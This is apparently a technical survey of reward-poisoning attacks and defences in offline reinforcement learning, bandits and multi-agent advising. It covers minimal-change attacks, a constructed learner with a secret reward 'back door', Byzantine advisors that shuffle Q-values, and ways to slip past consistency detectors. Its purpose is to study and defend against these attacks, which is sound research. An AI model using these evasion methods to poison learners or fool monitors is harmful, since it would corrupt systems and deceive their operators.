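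All the attacks succeeded in three larger experiments, which used both the square-root measure and the plain sum. In one grid, the attacker wants the agent to take a shortcut through two squares with a penalty of 10 each instead of a longer route through squares with a penalty of 1 each. In another, the attacker wants the agent to walk to a distant goal with a reward of 2 instead of a nearby one with a reward of 1. In the last experiment, a controller learns to drive a simulated vehicle from 400 records, and the attacker moves its destination by one unit.

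| Task | Cost by square root (size of honest rewards) | Cost by sum (size of honest rewards) | Rewards changed when minimizing the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 2.64 (21.61) | 3.27 (105) | 1 |
| Distant goal | 0.38 (11.09) | 1.05 (121) | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 (112.94) | 5.44 (2,088.57) | 10 of 400 |

The two measures lead to very different poisoned files. The square-root measure gives large changes extra weight, so the attacker spreads many small ones over the data. In the vehicle's file, the changes are about 0.04 per reward, while a typical unaltered reward is between 5 and 6. Under the sum, one change of 1 counts the same as ten changes of 0.1, so the attacker concentrates on the few rewards with the most influence.

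In the short-cut task, the attacker needed to change only one reward. The agent stays at the goal after arriving, and the rewards there were originally 0. The attacker raised the reward for one action at the goal to 3.27, which the agent can collect repeatedly. Because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more, the agent tries to reach the goal quickly, even though this means crossing two heavily penalized squares.

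The single false reward in this task seems easy to detect, since no genuine reward is above 2 and a simple range check would find it, although Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks on so few rewards can be harder to detect. The ten false rewards in the vehicle's file might also be detectable, because the simulated rewards follow an exact formula that the other 390 records still fit.

### The trace of the margin

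An attack that makes the smallest total squared change to the rewards also leaves a trace that doesn't depend on the size of its changes. Suppose a single state has two actions with honest rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and an attacker wants the second action to win by 0.1. The first action is 0.4 ahead, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.5. Lowering the first reward by 0.5 gives a squared change of 0.25. Lowering the first reward by 0.25 and raising the second by 0.25 gives a total of 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, which is the minimum. The false rewards are therefore 0.75 and 0.85, exactly 0.1 apart.

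The second action now leads by exactly 0.1. A larger lead would require changing the rewards more, and a smaller one would fall short of the attacker's goal. Suppose a third action has an honest reward of 0.9. The attack that changes the rewards least then sets the target's reward to 0.9 and both of the others to 0.8, so two actions whose rewards used to differ are now tied.

The attacker's program uses the same margin in every state, so the target action leads by exactly that margin wherever the attacker lowered a competing action only as far as necessary. Such a lead in one state could be a coincidence. If honest leads were spread evenly over a hundred possible values, however, three given states would share the same lead by chance in one of 10,000 datasets, and ten states almost never would. A detector can look for this repetition without knowing the true rewards.

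The smallest change to the rewards is therefore not the hardest to detect. An attacker who changes the rewards slightly more can remove the trace by varying the lead from state to state. In the example with two actions, a lead of 0.17 requires a total shift of 0.57 instead of 0.5, which is only 14% larger by the square-root measure.

### A defence that assumes a thrifty attacker

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use the trace the attack leaves to limit the damage. They define a policy's score as its expected total discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. Their attacker makes the smallest change, by the square-root measure, that puts the target policy's score at least ε above that of every other policy that always picks the same action in a given state. The attacker only needs to compare the target policy with policies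 that differ from it in one state. States that the agent rarely visits contribute little to the score, so the lead in Q-values must be larger there. A detector for this version of the attack should therefore look for equal leads in scores.

The defender sees only the false rewards R̂, but can work out the target policy, because it is the best policy under R̂. The defender then solves

max over π of min over R of ρ(π, R), subject to R̂ = A(R, π†, ε)

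Here ρ(π, R) is the score of policy π under rewards R, and A(R, π†, ε) is the set of rewards produced by the smallest attack on R. The defender considers every set of true rewards that the attacker could have turned into the observed ones, and picks the policy whose worst score over all of them is highest.

In the example with two actions, the defender sees 0.75 and 0.85 and knows that the margin is 0.1. The cheapest attack moves both rewards by the same amount, so the true rewards must have been 0.75 + k and 0.85 − k for some k of zero or more. An agent that picks the first action with probability p can expect

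0.85 − 0.1p + (2p − 1)k

If p is below one half, the expected reward falls without limit as k grows. If p is one half or more, the worst case is k = 0, and the expected reward there is highest when p is exactly one half. So the defender chooses each action with probability one half and expects 0.8 whatever k is. The true k is 0.25, and an undefended agent would always choose the second action and get 0.6.

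The same reasoning works with many states. Undoing the attack means making the target policy look worse and making the alternatives that trail it by exactly ε look better. The defender considers only policies whose score this correction cannot lower, and picks the one that scores highest under the false rewards. This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly for small tasks (in under two seconds for a chain of 100 states).

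Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the false ones. The defender can therefore calculate a lower bound on the policy's true score without knowing the true rewards. The target policy's true score, however, can be arbitrarily low.

On a chain of four states, the best policy has a true score of 0.34 and the attacker's target policy has a true score of −0.42. The defended agent scores 0.03 under both the true and the false rewards. In this example, the defence recovers more than half of the score lost to the attack, but the agent still scores far below the best policy.

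If actions affect rewards but not which state comes next, this defence cuts the loss roughly in half, apart from a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. In the example with two actions, the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no defence can guarantee a much smaller fraction of the original loss. When actions do affect later states, the defended policy can be worse than the target policy for some true rewards, although its floor still holds.

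### Guessing the margin

In practice the defender does not know the margin and has to guess an upper limit for it. If the data are poisoned, guessing too high does no harm, because the defender looks for the smallest lead that the target policy has over any alternative, and in poisoned data this is the attacker's margin. In the example, a defender who guesses 0.2 still finds the lead of 0.1 and tosses the coin as before.

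If the guess is too low, the defender misses the attack. A defender who expects margins of at most 0.05 will accept a lead of 0.1 as real, choose the second action every time and get 0.6. A high guess can cause a false alarm when the data haven't been poisoned. If the true rewards are 0.75 and 0.85, the agent gets 0.8 on average by tossing a coin, when it could have had 0.85. In this example, the miss reduces the reward by four times as much as the false alarm.

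An attacker who knows the guess can choose a larger margin. To beat a guess of 0.2 with a lead of 0.25, the attacker must shift the two rewards by 0.65 in total, which is 30% more than in the original attack. Whether that deters the attacker depends on how important it is to keep the changes small. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender adjust the defence's parameter from round to round, but a defender who trains only once on one file has no later round in which to adjust it.

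Noise also makes the defence harder, and Banihashem and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards either before or after the attack. Noise added before the attack did relatively little harm, since the attacker's program still produced exact leads. Noise added afterwards blurred the leads, so the defender no longer recognized all of them. Accepting roughly equal leads made the defence more robust to noise, but the defender can then also include actions whose rewards the attacker never changed. In these tests the defended agent still did better than an undefended one.

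The defence also depends on knowing what the attacker was trying to minimize. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) show that a floor exists and is easy to compute if the attacker minimizes either the sum of the sizes of the changes or the square root of the sum of their squares. If the attacker minimizes the largest single change, some poisoned files allow no floor. There is also none if the attacker's measure of the changes could be anything. The theory therefore doesn't cover an attacker who doesn't care about keeping the changes small, which may be the more realistic case when nobody is checking the file.

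### Attacking deep offline learners

The attacks described so far assume a learner that finds the best policy for its model of the task. Offline learners with neural networks are usually pessimistic instead, meaning that they avoid behaviour for which the dataset contains little evidence, since they can't test whether it works. Pessimism also gives some protection against false rewards. If every example in the dataset shows competent behaviour, an agent that stays close to the examples will be fairly competent whatever the rewards are.

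Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the policy contrast attack for such learners. Their attacker has the whole dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the learner will use. Because the aim is general damage, the optimal attack would be the one that lowers the agent's true performance the most within a budget. Their attack is meant to approximate this optimum.

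The attacker first trains a policy on a private copy of the dataset with the sign of every reward reversed, which produces nearly the worst behaviour that the data supports. The attacker also trains several good policies, five in the experiments. The attack then raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's choices, with larger increases for closer matches, and replaces the rewards of actions that resemble the good policies' choices with a low value. If an action resembles both, its reward goes up. The attack can mislead a pessimistic learner because the dataset also contains the bad behaviour.

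The attacker's budget equals the total change from reversing the sign of a random 30% of the rewards, which is about 60% of the sum of the rewards' absolute values. No single reward may change by more than twice the largest original reward. The attack on the vehicle's controller needed far less, 0.26% by the same measure, but that attacker knew exactly how the learner worked, and the learner was much simpler.

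Xu and colleagues tested the policy contrast attack on six combinations of a learning algorithm and a dataset for simulated walking or running robots. Without an attack, the agents' scores totaled 488.4, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level for one task. The policy contrast attack reduced the total by 32%, to 331.4. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random reduced it to 414.3, and two attacks adapted from earlier work on online learners reduced it to 402.6 and 359.4.

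The results vary a good deal between tasks. One agent's score fell from 80.2 to 31.9, while another's only fell from 91.0 to 76.2. In two of the six cases, a simpler attack did more harm than the policy contrast attack. In one of these, the policy contrast attack left a score of 37.8, while one of the adapted attacks left 1.7. On a dataset collected by a single mediocre policy, even reversing every reward only lowered the score from 81.8 to 67.7. This fits the idea that pessimistic learners are protected when the dataset has no really bad behaviour to imitate.

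The damage also depends on the algorithm. When Xu and colleagues trained four algorithms on the same poisoned file, AWAC was much more robust than the other three. They limited the attack's budget to keep it stealthy but did not test it against a detector. Because the attack could change a reward by up to twice the largest reward, some false rewards could lie far outside the honest range.

In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) make the largest changes to the records that the learner predicts worst. They report losses of up to 85%, but they too give no results from a detector.

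### Bounding the damage without finding the false entries

A certified defence comes with a proof that limits the damage any attack below a certain size can do. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. During training, it caps each record's influence on the policy and adds random noise to every update, without trying to identify false records. If a few records cannot noticeably affect the policy, an attacker who controls only those records cannot either. Differential privacy uses the same method to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data.

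In its simpler form, the guarantee is

J′ ≥ e^(−ε′) · (J − bδ)

where J is the expected total reward after training on the clean file, J′ is the same after an attacker has altered up to r records, and b is the highest total reward possible. The privacy budget ε′ (unrelated to the attacker's margin) measures how much r records can influence the result, and δ is a small allowance for unlikely events. If J is 90, b is 100, ε′ is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the poisoned agent can still expect at least 54.5. The more records the attacker alters, the larger ε′ becomes and the lower the floor sinks. More noise makes ε′ smaller, but it also makes the agent worse.

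Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and let each play ten times to estimate J. With a tighter version of the formula, they certify that an agent playing the Atari game Freeway would lose less than half its reward if an attacker altered 7.17% of the trajectories (a trajectory is the complete record of one episode). The figure for Breakout is 2.05%. COPA, a certified defence from 2022, reached only 0.008% for Freeway and 0.0075% for Breakout.

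This protection lowers performance on clean data. In Breakout, the average reward fell from 385 without noise to 268 at the highest noise level with one algorithm, and from 389 to 103 with another. In Freeway, it fell by around a fifth to a third.

For a simulated running robot, ordinary training gave an average reward of 96.5, and training with a medium amount of noise gave 87.0. The certified floor for the agent trained with noise is 48.8 if an attacker alters 10% of the trajectories and 23.2 if the attacker alters 20%. When Liu and colleagues reversed the rewards in 10% of the trajectories, the agent still earned 68.5, and with 20% reversed it earned 61.0. The floor may be too pessimistic, or a more effective attack may come closer to it. The test leaves both possibilities open because reversing rewards at random was one of the weaker attacks in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

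Because the calculation starts from a clean dataset, a designer can use it to find how much tampering a training method could withstand, but not to certify that a dataset of unknown origin is safe to use.

How much tampering the defence tolerates also depends on whether the attacker alters whole trajectories or single records scattered through the file. A trajectory of the running robot has about 1,000 records, but for the same floor, the defence tolerates only about ten times as many altered records as altered trajectories. A floor that holds for 200 altered trajectories would therefore hold for roughly 2,000 scattered records, or 0.1% of the file.

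The guarantee depends on how many records the attacker alters, not on the size of the changes, so it holds even against extremely large false rewards. The smallest attack on the vehicle's controller, by the square-root measure, makes very small changes throughout the file. The noise in training might weaken such an attack, but a guarantee that holds only when a few per cent of the records are altered does not cover it.

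## A bandit learner that checks its rewards for consistency

Xu and colleagues did not test their attacks against a detector. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, start with a detector and ask which attacks can evade it. They study bandits, the simplest reinforcement learning problems. A bandit has a single state, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. For example, a news site might learn which headline attracts the most clicks. Because the state never changes, an arm's honest rewards come from the same distribution in every round. The learner can check whether the rewards it receives from an arm seem consistent with a single distribution, even if it doesn't know the true rewards.

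### How an attacker captures UCB1

UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, pulls each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ · √(log t / n)

where t is the number of the round, n is how often the learner has pulled that arm, σ measures the noise in the rewards and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If σ is 0.1, then in round 10,000 the bonus is 0.29 for an arm with ten pulls and 0.029 for an arm with a thousand. UCB1 therefore never gives up on an arm completely, but it returns to bad ones less and less often. Its regret on honest rewards grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds.

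Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed how to make UCB1 pick a bad target arm almost all the time. Their attacker sees every choice and reward but doesn't know the arms' true averages. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone. Whenever the learner picks another arm after the initial round of pulls, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The learner soon prefers the target and rarely picks other arms, so the total change to the rewards over T rounds grows only with log T. In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB1 picked the worse arm in all but two rounds, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack.

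An attacker who knows T in advance can do it with even less total change to the rewards by making larger changes at the start, so that the total grows only with √(log T). Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reached the same rate and proved the first lower bound on the total change needed. "Near optimal" here means close to the smallest possible total.

The large early changes make these attacks easy to notice. Suppose there are ten arms, σ is 0.1, one arm gives rewards of about 1.0 and the target arm about 0.5. The learner has pulled each arm once and now pulls the better one again. The attacker wants to lower the better arm's average to 0.5, minus 0.72 to allow for uncertainty and perhaps another 0.1 to discourage the learner further, which comes to −0.32. Since the first reward was 1.0, the attacker has to report −1.64 for the second.

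### A test on running averages

The detector of Wang and colleagues keeps a running average for each arm and draws an interval around it after every pull, extending β(n, δ) to either side:

β(n, δ) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn² / 3δ) )

N is the number of arms and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the learner chooses. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, all of an arm's intervals should contain its true average. The detector raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for any arm have no point in common. This check is a version of a homogeneity test, which checks whether measurements come from a single distribution. The formula for β comes from Jun and colleagues, who used it to calculate the attacker's safety margin.

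With σ = 0.1, ten arms and δ = 0.05, the half-width β is about 0.36 after one pull, 0.28 after two and 0.056 after 100. In the example above, the first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36 and the second from −0.60 to −0.04, so the second reward sets off the alarm.

The probability that honest rewards ever set off an alarm is at most δ. For one arm after n pulls, a standard inequality limits the probability that the average is off by β or more to 6δ/(π²Nn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ/N for each arm and δ for all N arms. With δ at 0.05, the test has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm, however many rewards it checks.

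### Why the first reward matters

Suppose the learner's first pull gives a reward of 1.0. The lower end of that arm's first interval is 0.64, and every later interval for the arm must reach up to at least 0.64 to avoid an alarm. After 100 pulls, the arm's average must therefore be at least about 0.58 (1.0 − 0.36 − 0.056). This minimum rises towards 0.64 as the intervals narrow.

UCB1 picks the arm with the highest total of average reward plus a bonus. From about the 14th round onward the bonus is larger than β, so the first arm's total stays above 0.64 as long as the attack goes undetected. If the target's true average is 0.5, its total falls towards 0.5 as the learner keeps pulling it, and once it is below 0.64 the learner goes back to another arm.

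Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of times the learner picks the target is at most the largest of

3C/Δ,  81σ² · log T/Δ²  and a small constant

where C is the total change to the rewards and Δ is the amount by which the first reward exceeds the target's true average, minus β(1, δ). In the example Δ is 0.14, so an attacker with a small budget gets the target picked at most about 380 times in 10,000 rounds. Getting it picked 9,000 times would take a total change of at least 420, and that figure grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

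So an attack that works reliably must often set off the alarm. If the first arm's true average is more than about 0.61 above the target's, the test detects any such attack in roughly 95% of sufficiently long runs.

### An attack that stays consistent

If the target's true average is 0.7 instead of 0.5, a stealthy attack can work, because the average is above the 0.64 threshold that protects the first arm. Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the probability of an alarm at any point in the run is at most δ, the same limit that holds when the rewards are not poisoned.

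The attacker leaves the first reward of the first arm unchanged and uses it as a reference. When the learner first pulls any other arm except the target, the attacker lowers the reward to well below that reference, then subtracts the same amount from every later reward of that arm. The arm's averages all fall by the same amount and vary as they did before, so the test can't distinguish it from an unpoisoned arm whose rewards have always been low.

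The attacker must treat the first arm differently because its first reward was true. Each time the learner pulls that arm again, the attacker sets the reward so that the running average is as low as the test allows. With the target at 0.7, the theorem guarantees with about 95% probability that the learner picks the target in all but about 466 of 10,000 rounds. The number of rounds in which the learner picks another arm and how much the attacker must alter the rewards both grow rapidly as the first reward approaches the limit.

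A different test would detect this attack almost immediately. To bring the first arm's average as low as allowed on its second pull, the attacker has to follow a reward of 1.0 with one of −0.28, and unaltered rewards with a noise of 0.1 would practically never differ by that much. From then on, the running average also follows the formula for β exactly, with no random variation, much like the repeated margin in the attack that changes a stored dataset least. An attacker could avoid both signs by moving the first arm's later rewards to around 0.65, with their natural variation, so that the first reward looks like a lucky draw.

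The dependence on the first reward also holds only if the attacker doesn't know how large honest rewards can be. Jun and colleagues describe a cruder attack that subtracts a fixed amount from every reward except the target's. It works if that amount is larger than the biggest gap between the target and any other arm, but they don't pursue it because the attacker doesn't know the gaps. The test cannot detect this attack, even on the first arm, because the shift starts with the first pull.

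When rewards have a known minimum, the attacker doesn't need to know the gaps. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and an attacker who replaces every reward from a non-target arm with 0. The learner then settles on the target arm as long as that arm's true average is above 0. Every average for the other arms is exactly 0, so their intervals always overlap. This lack of variation would be suspicious if the arms normally gave rewards around 0.7, but not if the rewards were clicks on an advertisement with a 1% click rate.

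### Learners designed to be captured

Wang and colleagues also prove that some learners are open to stealthy attacks whatever the first reward is. Their example is a learner they constructed to behave like UCB1 unless it receives a secret sequence of rewards.

Each arm has its own code, a set of exact numbers. If the first reward matches an arm's first code number, the learner enters a mode in which it keeps picking that arm. It checks the code again only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and after each check it flips a coin to choose between that arm and a neighbouring one. If a reward doesn't match, the learner returns to UCB1 permanently. Honest rewards rarely match long enough to matter, so without an attacker the learner's regret still grows only with log T. An attacker who knows the code needs to falsify only 14 rewards in 10,000 rounds. The code numbers for an arm are close together,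 so the averages stay consistent.

This learner effectively has a back door, which would have to be built in deliberately. It shows that a learner can perform well on honest data and still be vulnerable to undetected attacks. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee against such attacks for a class of learners that includes UCB1. Learners in this class must have low regret whenever every average is close to its true value, regardless of their own random choices. An undetected attack on them fails if the first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than 2β(1, δ), which is 0.72 in the example. The constructed learner is outside this class because its behaviour depends too much on coin flips.

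### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000 rounds, repeating each 20 times. They drew the arms' true averages from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and kept σ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. In the first experiment, they used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB1 and varied the gap between the first arm and the target from β(1, δ)/8 to 64 times β(1, δ). The test detected the attack with high probability, usually just after the learner had pulled every arm once. The number of arms and rounds made almost no difference.

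Detection times varied more for ε-greedy, a learner that usually picks the arm with the highest average reward but sometimes picks at random. In these simulations, it picked entirely at random for the first 5,000 rounds with 10 arms and the first 15,000 with 30, and the changes to the rewards were smaller.

The consistent-shift attack ran to the end without an alarm. To check the role of the first reward, Wang and colleagues compared runs in which it exceeded the target's average by 0.8β(1, δ) with runs in which the excess was 1.2β(1, δ). As the theory predicts, the number of target pulls grew steadily with the number of rounds in the first group, and the attack failed in the second. If averages are drawn as in these simulations, the first reward is low enough for a little over half of randomly chosen targets. Twenty repeats are enough to show this contrast but too few to measure a false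 alarm rate below 5%.

The simulations test one detector against one older attack and one designed to evade the detector. They don't show which attack is hardest to detect in general. Giraldo and colleagues answer that question with a formula for the least detectable distribution of false values. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but don't otherwise say what it should do.

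### Fake records instead of altered rewards

Someone who wants to promote a restaurant can't rewrite other customers' reviews, but can add fake ones. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add records, each with a reward in the permitted range. The attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival arm a certain number of times, then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push that arm's average well below that of the arm the attacker is promoting. In an experiment with ten films and a million records, UCB1 picked the least popular film 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same number of fake ratings at random times, UCB1 picked that film 0.02% of the time.

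The learner in that experiment had no defence, but the homogeneity test would probably have detected the attack. With the experiment's settings, the attacker waits for 346 pulls, when β is 0.16. After that, the average can fall by at most a further 0.32 without triggering the test. The attack has to bring each rival at least 0.3 below the target, plus an allowance for uncertainty, and the rivals start above the target, so their averages would probably have to fall by more than 0.32. A second version of the attack adds the ratings in batches of ten to avoid suspicion. This would help against a detector of sudden jumps, like the one in the traffic-counting example, but the homogeneity test compares each average with all earlier ones, so a slow decline also triggers it.

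*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that takes place before the learner starts. Many systems give a new learner a log of past interactions, and this attacker adds fake records to the log and then does nothing more. The optimal attack is the one that uses the fewest fake records. If the target's true average reward is near the minimum possible, the optimal attack on UCB1 uses two thirds of the fake records to give the target high rewards and one third to give its rivals low rewards.

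The ratio minimizes the total number of records the attack needs. Raising the target's average by x takes a number of records proportional to x, because genuine rewards gradually dilute the praise. Suppressing the rivals takes a number proportional to 1/x², because they are easier to keep below a higher target average. The total, ax + b/x², is smallest when ax is twice b/x². Earlier attacks on bandits mostly suppressed rivals, while Amazon sellers are known to have paid for five-star reviews of their own products.

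In the experiments, the target was the film *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated at least four out of five. The log contained five genuine ratings for each of ten films. For a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, including about 82,000 high ratings for *Glitter*. UCB1 then picked *Glitter* in every round after deployment.

An operator who looked at the log would find more than two thousand fake ratings for every genuine one. Even if nobody looked, the homogeneity test would raise an alarm after about 2,300 genuine ratings, because the film's average starts near 1 and then falls as real viewers rate it. The rivals' ratings would not reveal the attack, since the learner never picks the rivals again. In the attack by Jun and colleagues, by contrast, the rivals' rewards reveal the attack and the target's are honest. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their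 learner treats all its starting data as reliable, and they leave filtering and auditing to future work. They also assume that the genuine log is small.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

A learner can also limit the damage from false rewards without trying to detect them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, first widen the learner's confidence intervals to allow for a known amount of corruption C. This works, but the learner's regret is then proportional to C even if nobody attacks. They therefore run two learners side by side, a fast one that is easily misled and a slow one that chooses only with probability 1/C. With 95% probability, the slow learner receives at most about 6 of the total corruption during its exploration phase, however large C is.

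Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proposed BARBAR, which doesn't need to know the total corruption C. It divides time into periods of rapidly increasing length and chooses arms in each period using only the rewards from the previous one. It never eliminates an arm, so it can recover after an attacker makes a good arm look bad. With K arms, corruption adds a term proportional to KC to its regret, whereas in the 2018 bound KC multiplies the normal regret. For 10 arms and a total corruption of 50, KC is 500.

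This guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses each change before seeing which arm the learner picks in that round. Jun and colleagues' attacker sees the choice first. Rangi and colleagues show that such an attacker can mislead any learner whose regret without an attack grows with log T, using a total change that grows only with log T. They also prove that UCB1 withstands any total change that grows more slowly, because whatever rewards it receives, it pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t once t is large enough.

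A learner that explores more is harder to mislead but loses more reward when nobody attacks. In the bandit experiments of Sasnauskas and colleagues, a transformer trained against reward poisoners had a regret of 14.5 under an attacker trained to mislead it. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm with the estimated probability that it is the best, had a regret of 28.4 under an attacker trained against it. Without an attacker, Thompson sampling did better, with a regret of 8.9 compared with 12.4 for the transformer.

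Several learners working together can do better if most of them receive honest data. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) extends BARBAR to agents in a network. Each agent collects its neighbours' averages for an arm, discards the highest and lowest, and uses the rest. If the share of corrupted neighbours stays below a preset limit, which must be less than half, the guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the false rewards. If more neighbours are corrupted, the regret again includes a term proportional to the total corruption.

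### Paying for true rewards

Rangi and colleagues let the learner check some rewards against a trusted source, for example through a secure connection or an audit. Checking takes extra resources, so the learner should do it as rarely as possible. Their simplest learner, Secure-ETC, checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with high confidence. It then picks that arm for the rest of the run and ignores further rewards, so the attacker can no longer affect its choices.

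On average, both the number of checks and the regret grow only with log T, however much the attacker falsifies. No learner can achieve this regret if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T. There is a small chance that Secure-ETC never gathers enough evidence to stop exploring, so the paper also proposes Secure-UCB, which spreads its checks over the run and has the same guarantees.

The number of checks also grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is now the gap between the best arm and another, so telling apart two arms with a gap of 0.05 takes a hundred times as many checks as with a gap of 0.5. A fixed budget of B checks may therefore run out before the learner knows which arm is best. Against an attacker with no limits, the worst-case regret is then at least proportional to T√(K/B). With ten arms and 1,000 checks, this bound is a constant times T/10. If the attacker also has a limited budget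 and must commit to each change before seeing the learner's choice, a version of BARBAR with checks keeps the regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, for a fixed number of arms.

Checks against a trusted source also expose the attack that the homogeneity test can't detect. Suppose an arm's true average is 0.9 and an attacker has shifted all its rewards down by 1.5. The recorded rewards average −0.6 and are consistent with one another. But a single true reward from the trusted source, near 0.9, would differ from that average by about 15 times the normal noise.

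## Robots that share Q-values, and an advisor that shuffles them

Agents that learn side by side often exchange Q-values, so an attacker can also mislead them by corrupting those values. A false Q-value misleads an agent about all the reward that follows an action, rather than about a single step as a false reward does.

### How agents advise one another

*Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) introduced the terms advisor and advisee for agents that are all still learning. An agent that is unsure what to do in a state asks the agents within reach, and those that have visited the state often enough to be confident may answer with an action, which the advisee carries out at once. Each agent has separate budgets for asking and answering. The method, known as AdhocTD, assumes that all agents cooperate.

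Other methods share Q-values. In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain that a recommended action can be harmful because policies keep changing, whereas an agent that receives Q-values can choose its own action. Their method, DA-RL, also accepts advice about a slightly different state. For example, a rescue robot that sees the eight squares around it can learn from a robot whose view differed in one square. The advisee adds random noise to such advice to allow for the difference. The noise is meant to speed up learning, not to keep out attackers. If the states match exactly, the advisee uses the advice unchanged.

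### The shuffle

Hossain, La and colleagues (2023), in *BRNES*, study robots whose advisors sometimes lie. The robots move left, right, up or down on a grid where the obstacles move at every step. They earn 10 for reaching the goal and 0.5 for collecting a bonus on the way, and lose 1.5 for hitting an obstacle. The lying advisors are Byzantine agents, which means they can send any false information. They know the rewards, the position of the goal and the state the advisee is asking about.

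A liar that always sent huge Q-values would be easy to spot, and one that sent tiny ones would have little effect. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the liar shuffle the Q-values among the four actions and inject false numbers close to the maximum reward. Suppose the advisor's true values favour going right:

| Message | Right | Up | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
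| Shuffled | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Shuffled, with an injected number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The shuffled message has the same minimum, maximum, average and spread as the true one, but it gives the worst action the highest value. A detector that checks only the set of numbers cannot tell the two messages apart, just as it could not detect the delivery robot's swapped rewards.

The injected 10 is easier to catch. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.8, a robot three steps from the goal can expect at most about 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, apart from the small bonus. The robots know where the goal is, so an advisee could work out this limit and reject the 10. A 10 would be plausible next to the goal.

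Hossain and colleagues justify their choice of attack by claiming that any optimal false advice would be "difficult to distinguish from benign data". They don't define "optimal", prove the claim or test the false advice against a detector. If the optimal attack is the one that is hardest to detect for a given amount of damage, the claim is nearly true by definition, but nothing shows that shuffling is optimal. If it is the attack that makes the smallest total change or does the most damage, the claim is false in general. The attack with the smallest total change to a stored dataset leaves the same margin in state after state, and the equivalent attacks on bandits make large changes early on.

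### What the privacy rule reveals

Honest advisors in BRNES also send false numbers, because an advisee might be a spy. A spy that asked about every state and action could reconstruct an advisor's Q-table and infer its movements. In a test without protection, the spy succeeded about 70% of the time within 3,000 episodes.

The protection is randomized response, in which a participant gives its true answer only with a certain probability and otherwise picks another at random. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives the rule for k possible answers. The participant reports the true one with probability

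e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε)

and each of the others with probability 1 / (k − 1 + e^ε), where ε is the privacy budget. In BRNES, the possible answers are the advisor's own four Q-values for the state. The advisor applies the rule separately to each action and divides the budget equally among them. With the experiment's ε of 1, each action gets 0.25. Since e^0.25 is 1.284, the advisor reports the true value for an action with probability 1.284/4.284, or 0.30, and each of the other three with probability 0.23.

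Hossain and colleagues don't calculate the consequences of this rule, but some are easy to work out. Honest advice is close to random, with all four values correct in only 0.8% of messages, compared with 0.4% if the advisor picked every value at random. At first sight, this noise seems to make false advice impossible to detect.

But the rule usually repeats some values and leaves out others. An honest advisor with the values 6, 5, 4 and 3 might send 5, 5, 3 and 6. If the four true values differ, only about 9.5% of honest messages contain all of them, while a pure shuffle always does. A detector that raised an alarm after three messages in a row without a repeat would flag an honest advisor in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of three messages, and would catch the shuffler every time. This works even when the true values and the best action are unknown.

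The test fails if any of the true values are equal. Early in training, for example, several actions may still have the same starting value, so even a shuffled message contains repeats. An attacker can also evade the test by drawing each number at random from the four values, with replacement. About 9.4% of such messages contain no repeat, almost the same as for honest advice. Even a detector that knew the advisor's true values would then need roughly 200 messages to keep both the false alarm and miss rates near 5%.

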